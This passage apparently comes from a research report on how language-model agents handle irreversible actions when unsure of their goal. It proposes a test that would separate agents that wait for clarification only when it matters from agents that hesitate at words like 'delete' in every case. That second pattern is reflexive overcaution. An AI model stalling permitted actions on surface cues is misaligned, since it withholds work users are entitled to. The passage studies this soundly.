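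No study found for this report varies both how uncertain a language-model agent is about its goal and how far ahead it has reason to plan. The closest work on goal uncertainty is by Zhao and colleagues, who varied the ambiguity of the request and, for some agents, the reversibility of the action, but not the time frame. A fuller test could ask an agent to choose between two irreversible actions and vary whether the user will clarify the request before the agent has to commit, whether the answer could change its choice, and whether the consequences fall within the period it has been told to care about. An agent that valued options as a means to a better choice would wait only when all three were true, while one that had only learned to be wary of words like "delete" and "permanent" would hesitate equally often in every version.
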